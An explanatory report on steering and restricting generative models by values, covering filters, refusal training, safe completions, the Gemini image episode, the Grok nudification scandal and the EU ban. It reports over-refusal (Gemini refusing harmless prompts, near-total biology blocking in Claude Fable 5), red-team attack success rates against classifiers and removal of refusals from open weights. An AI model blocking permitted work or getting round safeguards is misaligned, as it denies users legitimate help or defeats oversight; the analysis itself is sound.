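# Aligning generative models with cultural, ecological and legal values: the limits of restrictions added afterwards and the methods for steering models

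## Generative models, values and the points where developers can intervene

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models that write text, while Midjourney and DALL-E 3 make pictures. People ask these systems for recipes and code, and also for advice on decisions that affect other people and places. That advice includes assumptions about how people should live, what the law permits and how much nature matters.

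Studying those assumptions requires a definition of "value" that doesn't depend on a machine caring about anything. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt (the text a user types) as value-laden if it calls for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and not just a fact, such as its current immigration rate. The study collects many responses on a topic and uses a second model to rate how far each one supports, opposes or stays neutral on it. The averages of these ratings are the model's value on the topic, so a value in this sense is a statistical tendency in the model's responses. The model's default stance is the position it takes when the prompt names no perspective.

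### Three kinds of value in one answer

Suppose a user in Ghana asks a chatbot for a business plan for two hectares of land beside a wetland. Assume, for this example, that local law forbids building within 50 metres of the water without a permit.

Cultural values are a community's shared ideas about how to live, such as who makes decisions and what relatives owe one another. A plan that lists the user as sole owner and recommends mortgaging the land expresses different values from one that opens with a family meeting, though the second may be just as good business. Researchers often compare a model's answers with national values surveys, but country is a rough guide at best. Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* that values also differ over time and from person to person.

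Legal values concern what the law of the relevant place requires and permits, and respect for its procedures. The example output is the plan's one-line instruction to apply for the wetland permit before signing with a builder.

Ecological values are concern for living systems and the environment, and a model can be called "ecological" in two senses. The first concerns the content of its output. A plan that leaves a reed bed standing because it absorbs floods and shelters birds is ecological in this sense. The second concerns the electricity and water used to train and run models, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists among the harms that language models do to society. The two senses can conflict. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computation at the time of use, according to the *International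 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model that works through drainage and bird habitat before recommending anything may therefore give better ecological advice but use more electricity and water.

### How a model turns a request into an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and calculates again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

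The model writes a business plan by repeating the same loop perhaps a thousand times. Every possible plan *y* in answer to a request *x* therefore has a probability, π(*y*|*x*), which is tiny but can be compared with that of any other plan. Image generators work differently inside, but they too can turn one prompt into many possible pictures, some much more likely than others. Two users who type the same wetland request can get different plans. The model only tends to propose draining wetlands, and no line of its code contains an instruction to do so that somebody could find and delete.

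The tendency is encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations. A large model has billions of weights, and training sets them in stages.

During pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each incorrect prediction of the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. For example, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early base model produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

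Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that responds to instructions. Developers first train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and train the model to produce the better kind. Many developers add tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some also add a phase of training on more specialised data between pre-training and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this phase as "midtraining" and notes that the term has had no standard meaning.

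In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, and only the input text and the activations change. Activations are the numbers the network calculates from that text to produce an answer. A model is only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

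### Where values enter the wetland plan

Values begin to shape the plan before the user types anything. People from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of models' training text, and Jurafsky and Martin say that this tilts the output toward their perspectives. If most waterside business plans in that text describe marinas and warehouses, the model is most likely to suggest those in Ghana too. Cleaning the data also involves values, since programs that screen out toxic text often flag harmless writing in minority dialects, including African American English. Filtering can remove a large amount of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested building safeguards into a model through its training data, used a blocklist that removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents.

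Researchers disagree about how much of a model's outlook is fixed during pre-training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training shapes a model most deeply, instilling whatever values the raw text happens to contain, and that values added later are superficial and easy for users to get around. It proposes rewriting the training text so that it teaches values from the first token. It is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

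Developers can next intervene by choosing the examples used in post-training, and the effect of this choice has been measured. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with three billion weights separately on two public datasets. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, it rose by 0.01, and the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. The likely reason for the difference is that WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5, another company's model that is prone to neutral answers, and the new model learned to imitate them. Further training on standard preference pairs changed little. The study measured only what happened after pre-training, so it doesn't refute Aydin and colleagues, but a 0.38 shift from the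 choice of dataset is large for a superficial change.

The next point of intervention is the system prompt, which the operator places before the user's input. Claude's system prompt is thousands of tokens long and includes guidance on users' well-being. A Ghanaian bank that builds a business adviser on another developer's model could use the system prompt to instruct it to seek the highest return on a loan or to check permits, and the same weights would produce different plans.

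A person with access to a model's weights can also change its internal state while it runs. Each token of the request becomes a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 of them, which passes through the network layer by layer. In activation steering, a developer adds a chosen direction, called the steering vector, to these numbers to shift the output, for example toward environmental caution, if the developer can find a direction that corresponds to it.

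A filter, a separate program that scores a request or an output and blocks it above some threshold, may then check the finished plan. Candello and colleagues at IBM studied a gentler method, which rewrites a response instead of blocking it. Their small "mitigator" model receives the user's prompt, the main model's response and the name of a risk, such as social bias, violent content or profanity, and writes a cleaner response. Both methods depend on somebody having named the risk. A plan to drain a wetland without profanity or violence in its text will pass unless an operator has made wetland loss a category.

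The main model can miss an unnamed harm in the same way. *AI needs to align with human values* (CNRS News, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot by researchers in Paris. All three systems recognised an affront to a man's dignity when asked about one. In another scenario, a rich family at a picnic wants two servants to take turns holding up an awning in place of a missing pole. Two of the three systems drew up a timetable when asked how often the servants should switch. Only one warned that fish from a freezer that had lost power might be unsafe when asked for a recipe for it. The test put a few scenarios to chatbots from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often current systems fail like this. But the wetland request has the same form, because the user asks about profit and doesn't mention the harm.

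Law can affect the plan in two ways: it can bind the people and companies involved, with penalties for the developer, the bank or the user, and it can serve as a design target for the AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) uses "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and maps three research pathways toward it. The paper distinguishes this from regulating developers and doesn't present it as a substitute. In both cases, someone has to decide whose law applies. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer or user is based, and where anyone affected by the decision lives. If the user is in Ghana, the developer in California and the servers in Ireland, three legal systems could apply to a plan for one plot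 of land.

### Restricting and steering

These interventions change what users receive in one of two ways. A restriction removes outputs, while steering changes the relative likelihood of outputs across the whole range. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training models to prove theorems, gives the mathematics for both.

For a filter, let *r*(*y*,*x*) be 1 if output *y* is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The filtered probabilities are

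p(*y*|*x*) ∝ π(*y*|*x*) · *r*(*y*,*x*),

where ∝ means "equal, once everything is rescaled to add up to one". Forbidden outputs drop to zero and the rest keep their proportions. Training with a reward *v*(*y*,*x*), plus a penalty for straying from the original model, aims instead at

p(*y*|*x*) ∝ π(*y*|*x*) · exp(*v*(*y*,*x*)/β),

where a smaller β means a stronger push. Suppose that only three wetland plans are possible. The filter blocks the first; the reward scores the plans 0, 0.5 and 1, with β at 0.5. The starting probabilities are invented.

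| Plan | Original model | After the filter | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the wetland and build a warehouse | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Build on dry ground, no mention of a permit | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Keep the reeds and apply for the permit | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Unlike steering at this strength, the filter guarantees that nobody gets the first plan. But the second plan is still three times as likely as the third, because the filter does not change the relative odds of the plans it lets through. The column assumes that the system draws again after a block. If it shows a refusal instead, six in ten users get no plan.

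This mathematics offers an argument for restriction. Of all the distributions that meet the constraint, the filtered one is closest to the original model, so it preserves whatever variety the model had. Reward training tends to concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs, and Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in reward-trained models to this concentration. That loss is a serious drawback if a model is meant to serve many cultures. However, filtering also preserves the original model's skew.

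A filter can also only choose among outputs that the model already produces. If the third plan were the only acceptable one, the system would need to generate ten drafts on average to find it, and more if the plan were rarer. Some aims also apply to a set of outputs rather than to each one. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) distinguishes pointwise constraints, which every output must satisfy, from distributional constraints, which set the share of outputs that have some feature. "Never omit the permit" is a pointwise constraint that a filter can check in each plan. But a filter that judges each plan separately cannot enforce a distributional constraint such as "Assume family ownership in about half of the plans", because a plan that assumes a sole owner breaks no rule by itself.

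The line between restricting and steering is less sharp than it appears in the table. With a yes-or-no reward, the steered probabilities approach the filtered ones as β shrinks to zero. Refusal also has features of both, because developers often train it into the weights like any other tendency, but it blocks the user as a restriction would. Prompts and steering vectors shift probabilities in ways that neither formula describes exactly. The points of intervention also differ in who has access to them.

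| Point of intervention | Who can use it | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whoever pre-trains the model | Steers; removing documents can also keep knowledge out |
| Examples and preferences | Anyone able to fine-tune the weights | Steers; can also train refusals |
| System prompt | Any company that builds on the model | Steers; can also order refusals |
| Internal state | Anyone who holds the weights | Steers |
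| Output filter | The operator of the system | Restricts |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts; developers, when they design for compliance | Restricts through penalties; steers as a design target |

A post-hoc restriction is a limit placed on a model after its abilities and tendencies have formed, such as a filter, a refusal rule or a legal penalty. Developers rarely rely on one alone. The *International AI Safety Report*, in its second update of 2025, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. This makes it useful to ask which aims restrictions can meet alone and which require a change in the model. A restriction can probably keep one recognisable kind of output away from users. Getting a model to include a required permit in a plan when the user never asked about it probably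 takes something other than a restriction, although a well-written system prompt might be enough without any change to the model's weights.

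## What filters and refusal rules can and cannot do

Developers rely heavily on filters and trained refusals to keep harmful outputs from users. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *SGM*, call external safeguards such as filters the main way to limit the misuse of language models.

A filter is usually a smaller model trained to separate acceptable text from unacceptable text. An input filter reads the user's request before the main model answers it. An output filter reads the answer, often while the main model is still writing, so the system can stop the answer midway. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open multilingual filter that labels text as safe or unsafe and returns the policy category that scored highest. The operator then decides whether to allow the text, block it, send it to another model or have someone review it.

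To train such a filter, developers often start from a list of rules, called a constitution, and use a language model to generate examples on both sides of each rule. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a rule that allows help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most strictly controlled chemicals. HaloGuard's developers pair harmful topics with harmless requests that resemble them, so that the filter learns where the boundary is and doesn't just react to the topic.

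Some answers look harmless when read without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more computing power.

In post-training, developers can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without a second program, by showing it how to decline and rewarding it when it does. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this training teaches the model to either comply fully or decline, depending on the user's apparent intent. In the paper's example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave full technical details when asked about igniting fireworks from a distance. It refused a more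 sinister-sounding request for the same information, although the information was equally dangerous both times.

### Thresholds and rare events

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the rate of such errors in advance by setting their exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the collection of real chats mentioned earlier. They then measured how often attackers got past the classifier.

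When harmful requests are rare, a filter with a low false-alarm rate can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 break a rule, and its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter stops 950 harmful requests and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 9% of its 10,940 blocks are correct.

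In general, let *b* be the share of requests that break the rule, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then

share of blocks that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, improving *c* from 95% to 99% barely changes the result, but cutting *f* changes it a lot. The newest filters have improved most on *f*. Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers" cut the success rate of attacks on Claude from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But they also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the successor refuses 0.05% of harmless requests and increases computation by about 1%.

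The saving comes from running a cheap check first. While the main model writes, a "probe" takes a weighted sum of its activations and turns the result into a probability of harm:

p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *k*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *k* are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. During the probe's training, developers average its score over a run of tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole conversation. Only flagged exchanges go on to a larger classifier for a final decision. The first check can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second look and not to a refusal. In an earlier two-stage version without probes, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

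The table reworks the example above with the lower false-alarm rate and the same 95% catch rate. The last row is for a much rarer kind of request.

| Rule-breaking requests per million | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |

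Requests for serious help with a biological weapon are presumably closer to the last row, so most blocks would be mistakes even with a very good filter. The filter can still be worth using, because withholding help with a weapon that could kill thousands matters more than inconveniencing 500 people in a million. Inconveniencing that many people would not be justified to block rude jokes.

Anthropic reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get past its newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. It doesn't give a simple miss rate for harmful requests. Determined users can still get round safeguards of this kind, as expert testers did with the earlier two-stage version after substantial effort. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear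 weapons. People agree unusually easily on what is harmful in that area, so a filter for disrespectful family advice would probably do worse.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless or lawful request, and some of it is deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its filters with a "safety margin", so that they block some requests it knows are probably harmless and are more likely to catch everything harmful. It made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

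Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests in which safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of practical tasks, where the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% overall.

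In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer blocked biology requests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. The company therefore says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to give trusted researchers special access for this work later.

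A developer can reduce over-refusal by loosening the filter's threshold or by making the filter better at telling harmful content from benign. Only the second avoids letting more harmful content through. *BioFirewall* (2026) illustrates the difference with tests of three Claude models on harmful toxin sequences and benign biological sequences.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused benign sequences |
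|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku had no over-refusal because it engaged with everything, including toxins. Opus refused far fewer benign sequences than Sonnet, while the difference between them on toxins is small enough to be chance. So caution doesn't require a fixed rate of over-refusal, and a 37.6% rate in one model doesn't show that restrictions must block so many benign sequences.

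Fable 5's filters send a blocked request to a less capable model, so a student with a harmless question still gets an answer, which is much better than a refusal. But a wrong block can also cost money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that, to disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests it blocks before any output, including those its biology filter flags. It also says that false positives are lowest in these categories.

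OpenAI has gone further and changed what it trains models to do with a sensitive request. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it replaced much of its refusal training with "safe completions", which judge the answer instead of the user's intent. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and reward the model with

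*r* = *h* × *s*.

With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. General guidance that points to the relevant safety standards might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model toward that kind of answer.

OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful, but it gave slightly more of them in response to openly malicious requests about illegal activity. OpenAI ran the study itself,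 but the reviewers judged the answers without seeing the safety policy used in training.

Safe completions are a good reply to the complaint that restrictions leave users with nothing. They are also a form of steering, because they change the relative odds of the permitted answers.

### The Gemini images

The best-known case of a cultural correction that misfired came in February 2024, just after Google added a feature to its Gemini app that made pictures of people. Google built the feature on an existing image model, Imagen 2, and tuned it to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators. In Google's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) writes that because people all over the world use Gemini, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, and probably not just one ethnicity.

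According to Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range of people. He said the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts altogether. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reports that the results that caused the outrage included Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to depict white people. Google denied that it had meant to exclude any group. About three weeks after launch, it stopped Gemini from making images of people. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and a stricter launch process.

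Google's aim was reasonable. If nearly all of a model's pictures of doctors or footballers show people of one ethnicity, the developer has good reason to change that default. But the aim concerned the mix of people across many pictures, and a prompt about a German soldier in 1943 leaves much less room for variation, even though it never mentions ethnicity. The correction needed to distinguish prompts that leave ethnicity open from those where the historical context settles it, which takes the kind of cultural knowledge that the correction was supposed to help the model with.

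One episode doesn't show that late corrections always fail. Better testing would probably have caught the Viking problem before launch, and Raghavan doesn't describe the tuning in enough detail to show whether a different method would have avoided it. The refusals may be more telling, because Google was trying to make its product work for everyone and the extra caution made it work worse for people who had asked for nothing harmful.

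### Norms that change from place to place

In the German soldier example, the prompt is enough to determine what a good picture would show, but often the answer also depends on where the user is. Suppose the wetland plan puts a building 30 metres from the water. Under the 50-metre rule from the earlier example, the builder needs a permit, but in a country with a 20-metre rule, the same plan is lawful without one. A single worldwide filter would have to apply either the stricter rule, which blocks lawful plans, or the looser rule, which lets unlawful ones through. Culture raises the same problem. A halal cooking site has a reason to filter out a pork recipe, but most cooking sites don't.

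People disagree about whether a safeguard has worked, even when they read the same text. In the study of rewritten answers described earlier, Candello and colleagues asked 57 people to judge responses on topics such as dress codes, patriotism and gender identity. Participants' native language and experience of working with AI significantly influenced their ratings. The sample was small and most participants had AI experience, so the study doesn't establish that whole cultures disagree. Still, developers can't assume that people everywhere will share their staff's judgement of what counts as a "clean" answer.

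The obvious remedy is to let each operator write its own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two filter models, released that October, that anyone can download and modify. They classify text according to a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. The Ghanaian bank could write "Flag any plan that builds within 50 metres of water without mentioning a permit", and a bank elsewhere could set the distance at 20 metres. Nobody would need to retrain a model when the law changed. This is a strong argument for filters, because changing a sentence in a policy is much easier than changing a tendency spread across billions of weights. However, these models need a lot of computing power and don't always beat conventional classifiers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*.

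Fatehkia and colleagues trained small filters on 17 written specifications, including two on religious content, three on diet and six on culturally sensitive topics. For each specification, language models wrote test questions and answers that followed or broke it. A panel of other models scored the answers from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the filters learned to predict the scores. As the number of specifications grew, the trained filters did better than large general models that had the rules in their prompts.

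A filter trained only on English missed the panel's score by an average of 0.49 points on Arabic text. Adding Arabic training data reduced this to 0.41, close to the error on English. But the Arabic examples were machine translations of the English ones, and models, not Arabic speakers, assigned the scores. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can apply a written rule in another language, but it didn't test whether people who live by a norm would agree with the filter.

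Custom filters greatly weaken the objection that one rule can't suit every place. But the operator still decides whose rule to write down, and its users may never see the policy.

### Preventing harm is not enough to make an answer good

A filter could now check the wetland plan for a permit, if somebody thought to ask for it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that a plan that passes every such check may still not be good. They compare safety research with early psychology, which made real progress by concentrating on mental illness but couldn't define a good life using measures of illness. They argue that preventing harm is likewise necessary but incomplete, because a model can follow every rule and still be mediocre or flattering. They want developers to aim at "human and ecological flourishing" as well.

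Their second argument is that lists of harms contain hidden value judgements. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making follows a rule that few people dispute. The same model may help to optimise a factory farm because animal suffering isn't on the list. Leaving it off is also a value judgement, though it looks neutral. Similarly, in the wetland example, a model developer that filters for violence and profanity but not for habitat loss has taken a position on how much habitat matters, whether it meant to or not.

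Safe completions would only partly solve this. OpenAI's reward counts the user's underlying goals and well-being as part of helpfulness, so a grader might give a higher score to a plan that mentions the permit, since an illegal building could ruin the business. Harm to the reeds and birds is harder to fit into this reward. Draining the wetland breaks none of the usual policies on weapons, hate speech or privacy, so the plan would get a high safety score. If the user wants a warehouse, it would get a high helpfulness score too.

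Laukkonen and colleagues also acknowledge the case for restrictions. They say that refusal rates for dangerous requests have risen from near zero in early language models to over 97% in recent ones. Harm prevention also has clearer criteria for success, because people can agree on what a model shouldn't do without agreeing on what makes a life go well. For anyone wary of paternalism, a short list of prohibitions has the further advantage of leaving everything else to the user. A model trained to promote flourishing has to work from some idea of what flourishing is, and it may press that idea on people who don't share it. *Positive Alignment* recognizes this danger and proposes that users choose their own targets, including plain obedience. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether models trained this way would give better advice.

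An operator can use a filter to get partway to this goal. A filter that scores plans from 1 to 5, as Fatehkia and colleagues' filters do, could pick the best of several drafts instead of blocking the worst. But someone would have to write the criteria for a 5, and the main model would have to produce a draft that meets them.

### Safeguards outside the developer's control

Filters that work from outside the model also have a theoretical limit. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no filter can tell from harmless ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. They accept that the model in their proof may be contrived. The result means that no such filter can be guaranteed to work on every possible model, but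 it doesn't show how often filters fail on the models people use. Anthropic's newest system falls partly outside the proof's assumptions because the probe reads the main model's activations.

A more practical limit is that safeguards depend on who runs the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter every request. Once it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them decides which filters to run, if any. The model's trained tendency to refuse is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Models without refusals are already public, and Fatehkia and colleagues used some to write the rule-breaking examples for their filters, because ordinary models often refused to write them.

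This access also has benefits. A Ghanaian university could retrain an open model on local business practice without waiting for a company in California to do it, and could remove a refusal that makes no sense in Ghana.

Some developers try to make a safeguard harder to remove by keeping the ability out of the model. They can delete documents before pre-training, as *Deep Ignorance* did, or use concept erasure, which alters an image model so that it no longer produces a given concept. This might work for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it is unlikely to work for a plan to drain a wetland, which takes only ordinary knowledge of building and business. Someone who runs an open model at home can remove its filters and refusals, and then only the law limits what they may build.

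## What regulation after release can and cannot do

The law can bind people whom a developer's filters and refusals don't reach, but legislators often act only after a product has done harm. For example, a recent scandal over images from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that runs inside the social network X, led to a new European Union ban in less than a year.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X released a feature that let users edit photographs with Grok, and many people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444. That is about 11,000 an hour. Euronews (2026)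 gives a lower rate for early January, about 6,700 an hour, with dozens of these involving children. The total is uncertain, and "sexualised" covers more than nudity. But at either rate, a process that waits for each victim to complain would fall behind almost at once.

X introduced two restrictions, both after the period the estimate covers. On 9 January it limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

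Five days later, the European non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers also found that the restrictions didn't cover every service through which people could use Grok. The published finding doesn't compare successful requests with refused ones or give the share of images that showed real people without their consent, so it isn't an error rate for the new restrictions. Grok did refuse when Euronews Next requested a sexual image on 20 January.

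Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, published on 3 February, reports that Grok still produced sexualized images in some cases where the reporters had told it that the subject did not consent. Because the reporters were looking for failures, their test doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. But a request should be easy to refuse when it says that the subject objects, so these failures suggest that the safeguards were weak.

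European law already applied to much of this. Regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and under data protection law (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Euronews attributes X's restrictions to the backlash that accompanied the European Commission's investigation. Existing law may therefore have helped prompt a response within weeks, although its effect is hard to separate from that of bad publicity.

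The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it, but it didn't prevent the release. Agerpres' *Nudification blocks the EU's struggle for more safety online* (2026) reports that the Commission had also fined X €120 million in early December for breaking transparency rules.

### What the European ban covers

In mid-January 2026, about 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban apps that create nude images of people. Parliament took up the idea in March, as part of a package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the ban began to apply on 2 December.

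The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material. The regulation prohibits three acts. Under the regulation, a provider puts an AI system on the market or into service, and a deployer uses one.

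| Prohibited act | Who is responsible | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing a system meant for making this material | Provider | The system's intended purpose |
| Marketing a system without reasonable safety measures | Provider | Whether such output was foreseeable and repeatable, and whether the safeguards were adequate |
| Using a system to make this material | Deployer | The deployer's purpose |

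The rule on missing safety measures matters most for general image generators such as Grok. A provider breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without making significant technical changes to the system, and the provider lacks adequate measures to prevent this and correct misuse. The system's ability to make such an image doesn't break the rule by itself.

The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Erasing the concept from an image model would probably count too. The ban therefore gives many providers a legal reason to use filters and refusals, so it isn't an alternative to them.

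According to the recitals, a measure is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably makes the prohibited output less likely. To prove this, a provider would presumably need test results, including how often its filter misses harmful requests. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, concludes that a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its measures are adequate.

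It is still unclear how strict regulators will be. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices predate these bans. In *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026), an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority says the measure is "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's purpose and use rather than on the technology itself.

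The ban also doesn't cover some of the pictures that caused the scandal. The recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and depict no sexual activity. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Grok's images included fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Such a picture would probably be outside the ban if the bikini covered every part the regulation lists as intimate.

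The list also raises a cultural problem. Soares cites a researcher on digital violence who points to AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women may experience such a picture as a serious violation of privacy even though it isn't sexually explicit. A narrow definition limits the burden on free expression, which is one of the regulation's justifications for it, but it also applies one idea of intimacy across the whole EU.

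Some critics doubt that the EU needed a new prohibition or adopted it properly. Offlimits (2025), a report from a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, concluded before the Grok scandal that authorities already had enough legal grounds to act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the AI Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

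Offlimits is right that much of this conduct was already illegal in many countries. But as Seck and Maier point out, the Digital Services Act helps only once somebody shares an image on an online platform. The new ban applies to the tool itself, so an authority can act against a provider even if its users never publish what they make.

### Enforcement on the first day

In a statement of 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that the EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps was starting to apply. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, 2026). People and organisations can also complain to an authority or go directly to court.

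According to William Fry, the limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a small website with a turnover of €1 million up to €70,000.

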